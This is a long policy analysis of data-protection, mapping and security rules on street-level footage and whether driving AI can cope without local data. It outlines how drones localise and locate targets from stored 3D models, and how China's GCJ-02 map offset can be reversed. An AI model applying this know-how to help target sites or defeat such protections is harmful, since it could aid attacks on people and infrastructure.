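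The GDPR does not restrict where a company sends truly anonymised footage. Footage that still contains personal data can easily be sent to countries whose privacy protection the European Commission has found adequate, including Japan and South Korea. China is not among them, so a company sending such footage there needs contractual safeguards that work in practice despite Chinese law. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, largely because the company had not shown that European users' data was safe from Chinese state access. The same reasoning could apply to a Chinese carmaker whose engineers in Shenzhen view unblurred European footage.

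### What the EU Data Act does

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people and companies that use a connected product a right to the data it generates. A car owner or a company that leases cars can ask the manufacturer for this data, or have it sent to a third party such as an independent garage. The right covers raw and lightly processed data that the manufacturer can readily obtain, so it may not cover camera footage that never leaves the car. It also does not cover inferences made from the data by the manufacturer's software.

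This is almost the reverse of China's direct-transfer rule, which keeps street data from the carmaker. But the Data Act limits who can receive the data and how they can use it. A recipient may not use it to build a competing product, so one carmaker cannot use it to copy another's car. The Act also excludes platforms that the EU classes as gatekeepers based on their size and market position, regardless of nationality. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a gatekeeper, so Google cannot receive the data through a user's request.

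A smaller part of the Act deals with foreign access, requiring cloud companies to take steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where this would break European or national law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting manufacturers refuse to hand over trade secrets if there was a high risk that they would leak to countries with weaker protection.

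### European measures on Chinese cars

No EU rule bans Chinese connected cars. Every new car must meet the same cybersecurity standard, a United Nations regulation that requires the manufacturer to manage risks such as hacking throughout the car's life. The EU examines how the manufacturer handles security, whereas the American rule depends on who owns the company.

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would bring it closer to the American approach. The revision would let the EU identify countries that pose a cybersecurity concern and restrict high-risk suppliers in 18 critical sectors, including connected and automated vehicles and drones. The proposal names no country and would not itself ban any car. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to it, and the EU would then have to assess the risks in each sector before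 imposing restrictions.

Some national authorities have acted sooner, mostly around military sites:

- **Poland.** In February 2026 the armed forces barred Chinese-made cars from protected military sites, though not from places open to the public, such as military hospitals. Other cars that can record position, images or sound may enter only with those functions switched off. Soldiers may not connect official phones to Chinese cars.
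- **United Kingdom.** In April 2025 newspapers reported that staff at RAF Wyton had to park cars with Chinese components at least two miles away. The base houses the country's centre for geospatial intelligence. The government said that some defence sites had stricter rules than others, but did not publish them.
- **Czech Republic.** In September 2025 the cybersecurity agency warned operators of critical infrastructure about products that send data to China, including electric cars. Operators have to take the warning into account in their risk assessments, but it isn't a ban.

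The Polish measure comes closest to treating recording itself as the problem, because it restricts every car with the relevant sensors, with stricter rules for Chinese ones. But it applies only at the gate, so a Chinese car may still drive on the public road outside.

### Do these rules mirror China's?

In February 2024, President Biden ordered the investigation that led to the connected-vehicle rule. He pointed out that China restricted foreign cars and asked why Chinese cars should operate in the United States without safeguards.

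Both governments believe that an ordinary car could gather intelligence for a rival. They consider who controls the company as well as where the car was made, and they pay special attention to military sites. The Polish and British measures resemble the restrictions that some Chinese officials had placed on Teslas.

The legal methods differ a great deal, as the question of who may film a public street shows:

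| Who wants to film | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domestic start-up with no mapping licence | Must work through a licence holder | Allowed | Allowed under privacy law |
| A carmaker from a friendly country | Must work through a licence holder | Allowed | Allowed under privacy law |
| A company from a rival power | Must work through a licence holder | No mapping licence needed, but a Chinese company can't sell connected cars or run robotaxis | Allowed under privacy law, except at some military sites |

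China's restrictions apply to friendly and rival countries alike, while American rules give Japanese and German companies almost the same freedom as American ones. The FCC's drone measure is an exception because it also covers allied manufacturers. The Justice Department's rules also affect allies indirectly, because an American company that sells covered data to any foreign buyer must forbid the buyer to resell it to the listed countries.

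The United States publishes the coordinates of its 736 sensitive areas so that companies know where the limits apply, while China and South Korea try to keep such locations secret. Foreign intelligence services can learn where to look from the published list, although many of the sites are already well known.

The Chinese government rejects the comparison. When the Commerce Department proposed its rule in September 2024, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and discriminating against Chinese companies. The charge of discrimination is accurate as a description, since the rule singles out two countries by name, but China's own mapping rules discriminate against all foreign investors.

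The United States argues that a Chinese carmaker's promise about its data is not enough because Chinese law may require the company to give that data to the state. In response to an objection during its consultation that the threats were hypothetical, the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that many of the risks were "forward-looking" and said it wanted to act before China could exploit them.

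A weakness in Biden's appeal to equal treatment is that China lets foreign carmakers such as Tesla sell connected cars if they keep the data in the country and work with licensed partners, while the American rule offers Chinese carmakers no comparable arrangement. A company such as BYD would need special permission to sell even a car whose software and connectivity hardware were entirely American.

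## How strong is the security case for these controls?

Governments defend mapping controls mainly on security grounds. Their argument combines four claims, and each would justify a different kind of rule:

- Detailed street data reveals military bases and vital infrastructure.
- Dense 3D data lets drones and missiles find their way when an army jams satellite positioning.
- Continuous collection shows how people and vehicles move.
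- A foreign company's fleet could spy for its government, or cause disruption on command.

### What a car sees that a satellite misses

Liu and colleagues write that the worry in China is that precise measurements of military bases could help foreigners mark critical areas. But anyone can already buy satellite images of most bases. The American company Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence) and Europe's Airbus both sell images with about 30-centimetre detail, in which a car is roughly 15 pixels long. Such images show runways, fences and radar dishes. Governments have sharper images. When President Trump published a picture of a damaged Iranian launch site in 2019, analysts estimated its detail at about 10 centimetres.

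The strength of the security case depends on the opponent. China can't hide a base from the United States by restricting foreign cars. South Korea has a better argument, because North Korea put its first spy satellite into orbit only in November 2023, and outside experts doubt that its pictures are sharp enough for military use. But North Korean agents can study South Korean web maps or buy satellite images through a middleman.

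Street recordings show details that satellites can't see, such as the height of a gate, the direction a security camera faces, the weight limit on a bridge sign and whatever stands under trees. These details could help someone plan a raid or sabotage. A pedestrian with a phone could also film a gate, but a fleet can film gates across the city without anyone selecting them.

Hiding sites on public maps can also backfire. In 2018 Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists found that the Russian company Yandex had blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey, which revealed their locations. South Korea avoids giving Google a list of its sites, but a user could still compare Google's blurred images with another company's pictures to find them.

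### How a drone finds its position from a picture

A drone can navigate without satellites by matching what its camera sees against a stored model of the ground. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PiLoT*, describe one of the most accurate systems. Most of the team work at China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university. The system works in these steps:

1. The drone starts with a rough position and direction. In the tests, these were up to 10 metres and 10 degrees out.
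2. Its computer draws the view that the stored 3D model would give from that position. It picks 500 points in the drawing, and it knows the latitude, longitude and height of each one.
3. A neural network converts both the drawing and the live picture into numerical features that change little with light, weather or season.
4. The computer tries 144 slightly different positions and directions. For each, it calculates where the 500 points would appear in the live picture, compares the features there, and adjusts the guess to reduce the mismatch.
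5. It keeps the guess that matches best and also fits the drone's recent movement. It then predicts the next position and starts again, more than 25 times a second.

The calculation in the fourth step rests on simple geometry. For a camera pointing straight down, a point that lies X metres to one side and Z metres below appears this many pixels from the centre of the picture:

u = f · X / Z

If the focal length f is 500 pixels and the drone is 100 metres up, a one-metre error in its position shifts every ground point in the image by 5 pixels, which is easy to detect. At 800 metres, the same error shifts them by only 0.6 pixels.

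The formula also shows why heights matter. Suppose the stored map treats a 20-metre roof as ground, and the roof lies 30 metres to one side. The true distance Z is 80 metres instead of 100, so the roof appears 187.5 pixels from the centre instead of 150. That would put the computed position off by 7.5 metres. *DSM-Free UAV Visual Localization via Latent-Depth Variable Projection and Structure-Adaptive Coupling* (2026) notes that good height data is hard to get and that poor data noticeably reduces accuracy at low altitude.

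Other teams have tried to manage with public data. *AeroMap3D* (Deng and Sentis, 2026) used satellite images, bare-ground heights from the US Geological Survey and OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. It avoids the roof problem by ignoring every match that falls on a building. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) needed no stored pictures. Its system finds buildings in the drone's video and compares their shapes and spacing with a public Microsoft database of building outlines. At street level, *Spotter* (Valls and Sanchez-Riera, 2026) matched video from smart glasses in Barcelona against building fronts in Google Street View.

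| Work | What it matches against | Reported error | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Detailed 3D model | Median 1.37 m on a 10 km flight, and 0.92 m on flights with a two-year-old model | Needs an existing 3D model and a rough starting position |
| Deng and Sentis | Public images, ground heights and OpenStreetMap | Mean 5.88 m over 55 km | Eight sites around Austin, Texas, with a known start |
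| Terlizzi and Fathian | Public building outlines | About 4 to 41 m | Located all seven flights within 254 km², and five of seven within 452 km² |
| Valls and Sanchez-Riera | Google Street View | Mean 12.17 m | People walking in Barcelona |

The Austin result somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Deng and Sentis estimated the drone's movement by adding noise to its recorded satellite positions instead of using real motion sensors. From single pictures, the mean error was 14 metres, which is still accurate enough to follow a route or reach a large building.

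A detailed 3D model adds the last few metres of accuracy to a drone's position estimate, and it also helps with targeting. Once the drone knows its own position, it can calculate the position of anything in its camera image. In a real-world test, Cheng and colleagues located a moving target to within one metre about 91% of the time. An army could pass such coordinates to its artillery.

### Navigation by camera in Ukraine

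Russia already uses a simpler version in war. Its Geran-4 and Geran-5 attack drones carry a system called Susanin, according to NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*. Before launch, the Russians load pictures of the ground along the route, and in flight the drone compares them with its camera's view. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, said on Telegram that electronic warfare doesn't affect a drone flying this way and that "ordinary terrain images from Google are sufficient" for basic orientation.

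That remark weakens much of the case for keeping ordinary maps from foreign companies. Russia also takes its own photographs of the terrain, according to *Insensitive to electronic warfare but dependent on databases* (2026), a report from the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Comparing the ground with stored pictures is also an old method, which American Tomahawk cruise missiles used during the 1991 Gulf War.

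Ukraine's options for defence don't depend on withholding maps either. A presidential adviser warned that the country might have to switch off road lights if Russian drones with ground-reading cameras attacked in large numbers at night (Stanovych, 2026, *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*). The same article says that Russia is studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which needs no pictures of streets. An American drone has already flown that way in a test without satellite positioning (D'Urso, 2026, *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations*).

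Street recordings matter more for machines near the ground. Without satellite positioning, the system from Valls and Sanchez-Riera had an average error of about 12 metres, compared with 46 metres for the best competing system that relied on OpenStreetMap. With good satellite positioning, the competing system was slightly more accurate, so the street images helped only when the signal was poor. Their database needed about 700 megabytes per square kilometre, which a small robot could store.

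Those images are expensive to gather from scratch. *AutoCompass* (2026) finds that all existing methods of matching street-level pictures to one another require costly dense ground data. A carmaker with a fleet in a foreign city collects such data as a by-product. The security worry about dense street data is reasonable in the case of ground robots and small drones that fly between buildings.

### Military use of commercial 3D models

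The company closest to this use is Niantic Spatial, whose shared 3D model lets a machine determine its location. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Vantor to combine ground and air positioning where satellite signals fail. Vantor's software matches a drone's video against Vantor's 3D data, and Niantic Spatial's software matches images from a camera on the ground against its own model, so a drone and a person can share coordinates. The companies planned field tests for early 2026. The announcement includes no accuracy figures.

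Niantic Spatial's *Spatial solutions for mission-critical operations* offers the technology to defence and intelligence customers. Hayden also lists analysing lines of sight and rehearsing operations among its uses. Someone planning a raid could check which windows would give a guard a view of the approaching team.

Some of the company's data came from Pokémon Go players. NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players* (2026) summarises a report in the Dutch newspaper Trouw that players who scanned their surroundings for rewards had unknowingly contributed to a system now intended for military drones and robots. Schenck (2026), in *Have Pokémon Go players been unwittingly helping military drones find their targets?*, writes only that the scans may have helped. The public record shows a partnership, a planned test and an offer to military buyers, but not that a drone has used players' scans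 in combat.

The case still supports one of officials' fears, that data gathered for a harmless purpose can later be used by an army. Chinese regulators never approved Pokémon Go. In 2017 an industry body cited the security of geographic information as one reason for withholding licences from such games.

### Tracks of people and vehicles

Of the four claims, the one about movement has the best evidence, and much of that evidence doesn't involve foreign fleets. In December 2024 Der Spiegel reported that Volkswagen's software company, Cariad, had left data on about 800,000 electric cars exposed online, including precise locations for some 460,000 of them. Journalists could track individual owners, among them police officers and suspected intelligence staff.

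Phone location data reveals as much. In 2024 Wired and two German news organisations analysed 3.6 billion phone locations from an American data broker and followed devices in and out of military bases in Germany, including Büchel, where the United States is thought to store nuclear weapons. In January 2018 a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava had already shown the outlines of remote bases in Syria and Afghanistan, because soldiers recorded their runs.

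Live data can also reveal a military operation. Early on 24 February 2022, Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute in California noticed a traffic jam on Google Maps near the Russian city of Belgorod, on a road to the Ukrainian border. The invasion began soon afterwards. Google later switched off live traffic data in Ukraine.

These examples justify strict rules for long-term location records of identifiable vehicles, regardless of manufacturer, but not restrictions on street video in general. A developer training a world model on short clips needs a few seconds of a car's movements, not a record of the same car parking outside a ministry every morning for a month.

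### Spying and sabotage by a fleet

Carmakers can see what their cameras record. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private videos from customers' cars in internal messages. A government with legal power over a carmaker could ask for such videos.

Remote disruption is also technically possible. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek cut the power of a Jeep on a motorway from miles away, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, tested a bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and found that the manufacturer could reach the battery and power controls remotely to update software and could, in theory, stop the bus. The American connected-vehicle rule would not cover that bus.

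None of these cases involved a government ordering a carmaker to act. The closest public example of spying through a driving project is China's case of October 2024, and outsiders can't check its details.

Mapping licences and data export bans offer little protection against disruption, because they control the data leaving a car rather than harmful commands sent to it. Testing the software, limiting remote access or excluding the supplier would address that danger more directly.

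### Can a government hide the coordinates?

Disguised coordinates are the easiest control to defeat. Programmers have published the formula behind GCJ-02, the official shift on China's public maps, and reversing it is simple because neighbouring points move by almost the same amount. If x is the true position, d(x) the shift there and y the published position, then y = x + d(x). Someone can take y as a first guess at x and repeat this step:

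next guess = y − d(current guess)

Suppose the shift is 500 metres and changes by at most 5 metres per kilometre. The first guess is off by 500 metres, the second by at most 2.5 metres, and the third by at most about one centimetre.

South Korea had Google hide coordinates instead of shifting them. A user can still get a junction's coordinates by finding it in a satellite image that has them. Hiding or shifting coordinates inconveniences ordinary users and slows down careless ones, but it won't stop a foreign army.

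### The officials' reply

Most of this information is public, but officials make a good argument that a collection can be sensitive even if each item in it is harmless. Li says the new danger is that someone can illegally gather precise locations over a large area in a short time. China's grading system reflects this concern. According to Li, officials grade geographic data as general, important or core based on factors such as accuracy, scale and how current the data is.

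A fleet of cars can observe a city's roads more often than a commercial satellite can. If 1,000 cars each drive 200 kilometres a day in a city with 10,000 kilometres of road, they pass each stretch roughly 20 times a day on average, and could notice a new barrier or a convoy within hours. A satellite can photograph the city a few times a day at best, and only in daylight without cloud.

Up-to-date imagery matters more as armies act faster. In Federal News Network's *Behind effective drone warfare, a living globe of geospatial data* (2026), Will Cocos says the targeting cycle, the time between finding a target and striking it, has become much shorter in Ukraine and in American units. An old image can still show a bridge or an airfield, but not the current position of a launcher that has since moved. In November 2024 a Ukrainian official complained that new Google Maps images showed military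 positions. Google replied that the images were more than a year old.

The reply is convincing for data that is fresh, complete and tied to exact places. By the same reasoning, old clips scattered across many streets, without dates or positions, should worry officials much less, and they are enough for a geotypical model. But the developer has the dates and positions before deleting them, and a government can't easily confirm the deletion. That is a reason to have a trusted organisation remove them before developers get the data, as a Chinese licence holder could.

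### Which data the security case covers

The ratings below are inferences from the evidence on each kind of data.

| Data | Security case | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running or live tracks of identifiable vehicles | Strong | They reveal homes, workplaces and troop movements |
| Close-up recordings of bases, ports and power stations | Strong | They show details that satellites miss |
| Fresh street images and point clouds of a whole city, with positions | Moderate | They help ground robots and low-flying drones, but most missiles and larger drones can manage without them |
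| Weights of a geospecific model | The same as for the places it stores | Someone who has the weights can recover the layout |
| Ordinary road maps, such as South Korea's 1:5,000 map | Weak | Satellite images and open maps show most of the same things |
| Disguised or hidden coordinates on public maps | Weak | Users can recover them |
| Blurred clips of ordinary streets, without dates or positions | Weak | They add little to what is public, although someone may still recognise a street |
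| Weights of a geotypical model | Weak | They describe no particular place, unless the model has memorised some of its training data |

The security case is weak for much of the data that a driving world model learns from and for most of what a foreign navigation provider wants. The rules don't closely follow the strength of the case. China requires a mapping licence for a quiet residential road as well as for the road past a naval base.

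### Does security serve as cover for protecting domestic firms?

When the security case for restricting certain data is weak, critics suspect that the rule's real purpose is to protect local companies. Trade law has a test that applies to such suspicions. In a 2019 ruling on Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, a World Trade Organization panel decided that a state may largely define its own security interests, but that its measures must plausibly protect them.

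India's own reasoning weakens the security case for its controls. When the government stopped requiring Indian companies to get mapping licences in 2021, it reasoned that data readily available around the world didn't need to be restricted. It still reserved precise data and street-level surveys for Indian entities. Foreigners can buy satellite images of India as easily as Indians can, so the remaining limits look more like support for Indian industry than a security measure. They may still help security, because the government can inspect and punish an Indian company more easily than a foreign one.

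In South Korea, Naver, Kakao and TMAP opposed Google's request on commercial grounds, and the government dropped its demand for a data centre while the United States was threatening tariffs. A demand that mattered only for security would have been harder to trade away. But security was at least part of the motive. In 2016 the government asked Google to blur sensitive sites, and Google refused. Ten years later, Google accepted conditions that include the blurring and address leaks more than competition.

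The evidence from American rules is also mixed. The connected-vehicle rule largely spares Japanese and German carmakers, which fits a fear of China better than a wish to protect American carmakers. The restriction on foreign drones looks more protectionist, because it covers drones from allied countries and exempts models with enough American content, even though that content doesn't prove their software is safe.

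China's system is the hardest to judge. Its rules also burden Chinese carmakers without a navigation licence, which a purely protectionist government would have little reason to do. But those carmakers can buy a licensed map-maker, as Xpeng did. Foreign carmakers can't, even if they come from a friendly country and would accept Chinese inspectors and keep all their data in Shanghai. Security concerns can explain why an inspector should control the data, but not why that inspector should also be a competitor. China's leaders may sincerely fear foreign mapping and also welcome the business that the rules bring to Baidu and NavInfo.

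## Can developers do without the controlled data?

The claim that control of the data gives control of the technology rests on four premises:

1. Embodied AI needs large amounts of real-world data.
2. The data is tied to place, so recordings from one country can't replace recordings from another.
3. A state can keep outsiders from collecting data about its territory.
4. Nothing else will serve instead.

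The argument needs all four premises to hold. The need for data is well supported. Waymo's driving models kept improving with scale, and *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) found that a driving model trained on 70 million frames got more out of the data if it also had to predict future images. China's licence system shows that a state can keep raw street footage from foreign companies, although companies may still be able to export a model trained inside the country. The two doubtful premises are that the data is tied to place and that nothing can replace it.

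### Does a driving model depend on the streets it has seen?

A driving model could depend on the particular streets it was trained on, or only on a country's signs, rules and driving habits. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured the dependence on streets in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. They used NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for models that turn sensor data directly into a driving path. It consists of recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and nearly 90% of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The researchers redivided the recordings so that test and training areas hardly overlapped. They trained one version of each model on the old division and one on the new, then compared the two on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on.

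The benchmark scores driving out of 100 for staying on the road, keeping clear of others and making progress. Three models that use cameras or lidar lost 3.4 to 6.1 points when they had no training drives from the test areas. A simple model that uses only data on the car's own movement lost 1.5 points, so other differences between the training sets probably explain part of the drop. DiffusionDrive lost the most, with a drop of 6.9 points where an earlier training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. Its share of outright failures rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

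The models had memorised roads. Some drew road layouts that no camera could see at the time, and the gap in driving scores remained when Poh and colleagues removed the part of the training that teaches maps. Software that drives without an HD map may therefore store a partial one in its weights, which gives officials a somewhat better argument for treating exported weights as surveying results.

Most of the driving skill still carried over. DrivoR, the best of the models, scored 89.7 in areas missing from its training data, against 93.2 for the version trained on them. The loss was larger when the researchers left a whole city, Pittsburgh, out of the training data. Two other models then scored about 11 points lower there and less than one point lower in the other cities. Löwens and colleagues had earlier run the same test with DrivoR and found no loss, but on a benchmark that partly uses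 computer-rendered scenes. Nobody has yet tested the same models on both kinds of scene, so it is uncertain how much performance drops in a new city.

### Moving a model to another country

Much of the public research on moving driving models between countries uses Boston and Singapore, because open datasets cover both. The two cities differ in road layout, and Singapore drives on the left. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained the SparseDrive model on Boston alone. The model's planned path was on average 0.61 metres from the human driver's in Boston, and 1.06 to 1.32 metres away in three Singapore districts. Letting the model adjust itself to the new scenes as it drove closed 10% to 36% of the gap. *RoCA* (2025) also tested SparseDrive on the move from Boston to Singapore and measured an error of only 0.54 metres without adaptation,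 so absolute errors from different papers are not comparable.

Variety in the training data can matter more than the country it comes from. Demmler, Häringer and colleagues, most of them at the car supplier Bosch, recorded over 400 hours of data in Stuttgart and in Sunnyvale, California (*Beyond Features*, 2025). They trained models to predict where nearby road users would be six seconds later, and measured the error of the best of six guesses. In Sunnyvale, the models trained in Stuttgart and Sunnyvale were both off by 0.71 metres. In Stuttgart, the Sunnyvale model was off by 1.78 metres and the local one by 0.71. The Stuttgart recordings were more numerous and more balanced between town and country, which probably explains the one-sided result. A model trained on both cities did best in Sunnyvale, with an error of 0.58 metres.

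Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, found something similar for a world model. The model's average error score in predicting recorded scenes from Miami and Austin was 0.228 after training on 63,000 scenes from a mix of regions, and 0.264 after training on 200,000 scenes from a single dataset. Better prediction does not necessarily mean better driving, but the result suggests that a developer shut out of one country can make up some of the loss by recording in several others.

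### How many hours of local data restore performance?

Wayve has published the most detailed figures on entering new countries. It began driving in the United States in October 2024 with software trained on driving in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that performance lagged at first, improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving, and improved 40-fold after another 400 hours, which brought it close to the British level. Collecting the 500 hours took eight weeks. The model had to learn four-way stops, right turns on a red light, and merging from short motorway slip roads.

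Wayve's software started from a better position in each later country. After training on British and American data, it performed three times better on its first drives in Germany than it had on its first American drives. In Japan, performance doubled within a month although only 1% of the data was Japanese, according to EVMagz. After three months, Wayve had one model for all its markets, with 2% Japanese data. Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, a company release, reports that training on combined British, American and German data worked better than training on local data alone in every region.

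These multiples are hard to interpret. UKTN (2025) describes the Japanese improvement as a doubling of the company's internal metric, which the reports don't define. A 40-fold improvement on a very poor start might still leave performance mediocre. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) is much less optimistic. It reports that current driving foundation models degrade sharply in new domains and that developers lack clear criteria for choosing between light adjustment and full retraining.

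If 500 hours is roughly right, though, the amount is small. Ten cars driving eight hours a day would record it in about a week. It is less than 4% of the video that trained GAIA-2, and a quarter of the 2,000 hours at which China's guidelines start treating raw video as important data, unless each camera's footage counts separately. Embodied AI may therefore need little data from any one country, even if it needs a great deal in total.

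Wayve has also driven in more than 500 cities without tuning its software for any of them. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes the first 90, which took 90 days and over 10,000 hours of driving under human supervision. Wayve had no data from 14% of these (about 13 cities) and only sparse recordings from carmakers and other fleets for another 47%. It therefore had some data from most of the cities, although the model seems to have worked with very little. All 500 cities are in Europe, North America and Japan, so Wayve's best evidence doesn't cover China, India or South Korea, the countries whose mapping rules matter most here.

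Waymo takes much longer because it aims to remove the driver. The Robot Report describes how taxi drivers from its Japanese partner, Nihon Kotsu, first drove the cars by hand to map seven districts of central Tokyo. They have been supplying driving data since April 2025, according to Just Auto, and the cars later drove themselves under the drivers' supervision. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* sets the launch of a driverless service for that year, at least 20 months after the first drives. Japan let Waymo record its streets, so a mapping ban can't explain the wait. Waymo spends some of that time on matters other than data. In London, it has spent months working with the police and ambulance services, according to City AM's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, and its chief product officer said that sirens and the meaning of flashing lights differ between cities.

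### Driving without HD maps

Tesla and Wayve show that driver-supervised cars can operate across wide areas without HD maps, but such cars may perceive unfamiliar roads less accurately than the usual benchmarks suggest. Poh and colleagues compared the lane centre lines predicted by DiffusionDrive with the real ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap fell from 0.34 to 0.12 when the model had not trained in the area. It fell almost as far for lanes clearly visible to the cameras.

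Extra detail in the map may not help much either. Demmler and colleagues gave their model speed limits, stop lines, and parking and shoulder lanes on top of an ordinary HD map, and measured no improvement in its predictions. They suggest that the model either could already infer these features from the basic ones or couldn't use them. In either case, a foreign company loses little without the most detailed map, but it still needs the recordings, which Chinese law also controls.

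### Public video and open datasets

The largest collections of public driving video cover more countries than any test fleet is likely to visit. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) assembles 3,847 hours of video from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili, filmed in 63 countries and regions. Software estimates the car's path from the images alone and discards the clips where the estimate fails. In one experiment, the team trained a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, on 200,000 Chinese samples and then tested it on samples from Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

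The model's ability to describe the scene carried over almost perfectly, with scores of about 92 out of 100 everywhere, but its ability to choose the right driving behaviour did not. It scored about 12 or 13 on driving behaviour abroad, while the same model trained on a worldwide mix scored 29.5 on a worldwide test. Even 29.5 is poor, so the experiment is weak evidence about good driving software, though it fits Tesla's experience of training on public video in China.

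Local traffic rules are easier to obtain, because governments publish them. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) tested several vision-language models on questions about driving in China, India, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Adding the relevant rules to the question as text raised the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-1.6, from 42% to 57%. Developers can also make some local data themselves. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) flipped American footage left to right, so that the cars appeared to drive on the left. A model trained only on the flipped footage misread real roads. After further training on a little real left-hand driving, its steering error was 7% to 16% lower than that of a model that had started from the original footage.

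Companies also publish their own good recordings. NVIDIA offers 1,727 hours of driving, recorded with several cameras and lidar in 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. These recordings are much better than dashcam video, but they average only 69 hours per country, less than the 100 hours that brought Wayve its first large gain in America.

### Practising in simulation

Simulation can teach a car to drive in a city where nobody has recorded any driving, provided that the developer has a detailed map. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, from Oxford, Delft and New York University, tested this with a method called NOMAD:

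1. They trained a policy to imitate human drivers in Boston.
2. They built a simulator of Singapore from its lane-level map, speed limits and typical traffic density.
3. They filled the simulated streets with copies of the policy and let them practise together. Each car earned a reward for reaching its goal and lost points for crashing or leaving the road.
4. They penalised the policy for drifting too far from its Boston habits, so that it continued to drive like a person.

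The Boston policy reached its goal in 42% of Singapore test scenes. A policy that learned to imitate human drivers in Singapore from 3,200 nine-second scenes (eight hours in all) did so in 55%. NOMAD used no Singapore driving data and reached the goal in 87% to 94% of scenes after 72 hours on a single graphics processor. The share of runs in which the car left the road fell from 36% to under 1%.

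This result depended on the local map, since the policy improved much less in Singapore when the team ran the same practice on Boston's streets. *TerraZero* (2026) reached a different conclusion with a policy that learned entirely by practice. After training on several American cities, it drove about as realistically in Singapore as a policy whose training had included Singapore, scoring 0.747 against 0.748. The difference may be due to the greater variety of streets in *TerraZero*'s training, since NOMAD's comparison used only Boston. The *TerraZero* policy had learned to follow whatever lanes were in front of it instead of keeping to one side of the road.

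NOMAD replaces local recordings with a lane-level map, which is among the data that China, India and South Korea control most closely. A developer might trace the lanes from commercial satellite images, where a 3.5-metre lane is about 12 pixels wide, but neither team tried this. The simulated cars also receive the positions of lanes and vehicles directly, whereas real cars have to work them out from cameras. NOMAD warns that its results don't show that a policy is ready for real roads.

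*TerraTransfer* (2026) addresses the camera problem. A policy first learns to drive in simulation, and a second model then learns to make the same decisions from real pictures. The second step used about 51 hours of recordings, but not the human drivers' actions. In simulated tests, the second model scored 0.490, while the best published competing method scored 0.452 with about 50% more data. The training and test datasets were different, but both include Boston and Singapore, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work in an unfamiliar country.

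Generated video is a weaker substitute for data from a specific place. It can vary streets that the developer has already recorded, but its streets are a guess when the city is absent from the training data. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to a system designed to generate driving scenes anywhere in the world. Zhang and colleagues add that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model in safety-critical use. A developer that trained on generated video of Shanghai might therefore be unable to prove that the video resembled the real city closely enough.

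### 3D cities from satellite images

*ABot-Earth 0.5* (Amap CV Lab, 2026) describes a substitute for ground surveys, a model that turns ordinary satellite images into 3D cities. The cities are made of Gaussian splats, millions of small coloured blobs that together look like a solid scene from any angle. Amap trained the model on 3D reconstructions of real cities, each cut into tiles 200 metres square and paired with a simulated satellite view. Given a new satellite image, the model generates a square kilometre in under 10 minutes. Amap estimates that 1,000 graphics processors could cover all the world's built-up land, about 800,000 square kilometres, in under 10 days. The first release includes over 300 cities.

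Laws on ground surveying hardly restrict this method, because a foreign company can buy satellite images of Seoul or Mumbai without sending anyone there. Mapping law can still restrict training, however. Amap trained on its own aerial photographs as well as public datasets, and China doesn't allow foreign-invested firms to survey from the air.

The result falls far short of a survey. Satellite images show roofs well and walls badly, so the model has to invent much of what faces the street. In Amap's own comparison, people rated Google Earth higher for the accuracy of shapes and surfaces, though they preferred the overall look of Amap's scenes. The model works at the level of an aerial view and does not yet produce street-level detail. A drone can practise avoiding buildings in these scenes, but a delivery robot can't rely on them for the real position of a front door or kerb. Amap also removed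 moving vehicles and pedestrians from the training scenes, so a driving model can't learn about traffic from the generated cities.

### Buying or crowdsourcing imagery

Developers that need real detail can pay others to collect it. Spexi, a Vancouver company, assigns drone owners hexagonal plots of about 10 hectares to photograph from 80 metres up. ASCE, the American civil engineers' society, reports that they have covered about 27,000 square kilometres in 300 North American cities, at a resolution of 2.8 centimetres per pixel or finer. Niantic Spatial now uses Spexi's images for its 3D models. Companies could collect such images in other countries that let private drone pilots take survey photographs and sell them abroad freely, but that excludes China and India, where developers would most need a substitute.

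Wayve combines its own recordings with data it buys from carmakers and fleet operators, each of which supplies too little to train a driving model alone. This works well in countries that let these partners share their recordings. A Chinese partner could more easily supply data for training within China, which would avoid exporting the footage but still require a licence holder.

### Robots in homes and factories

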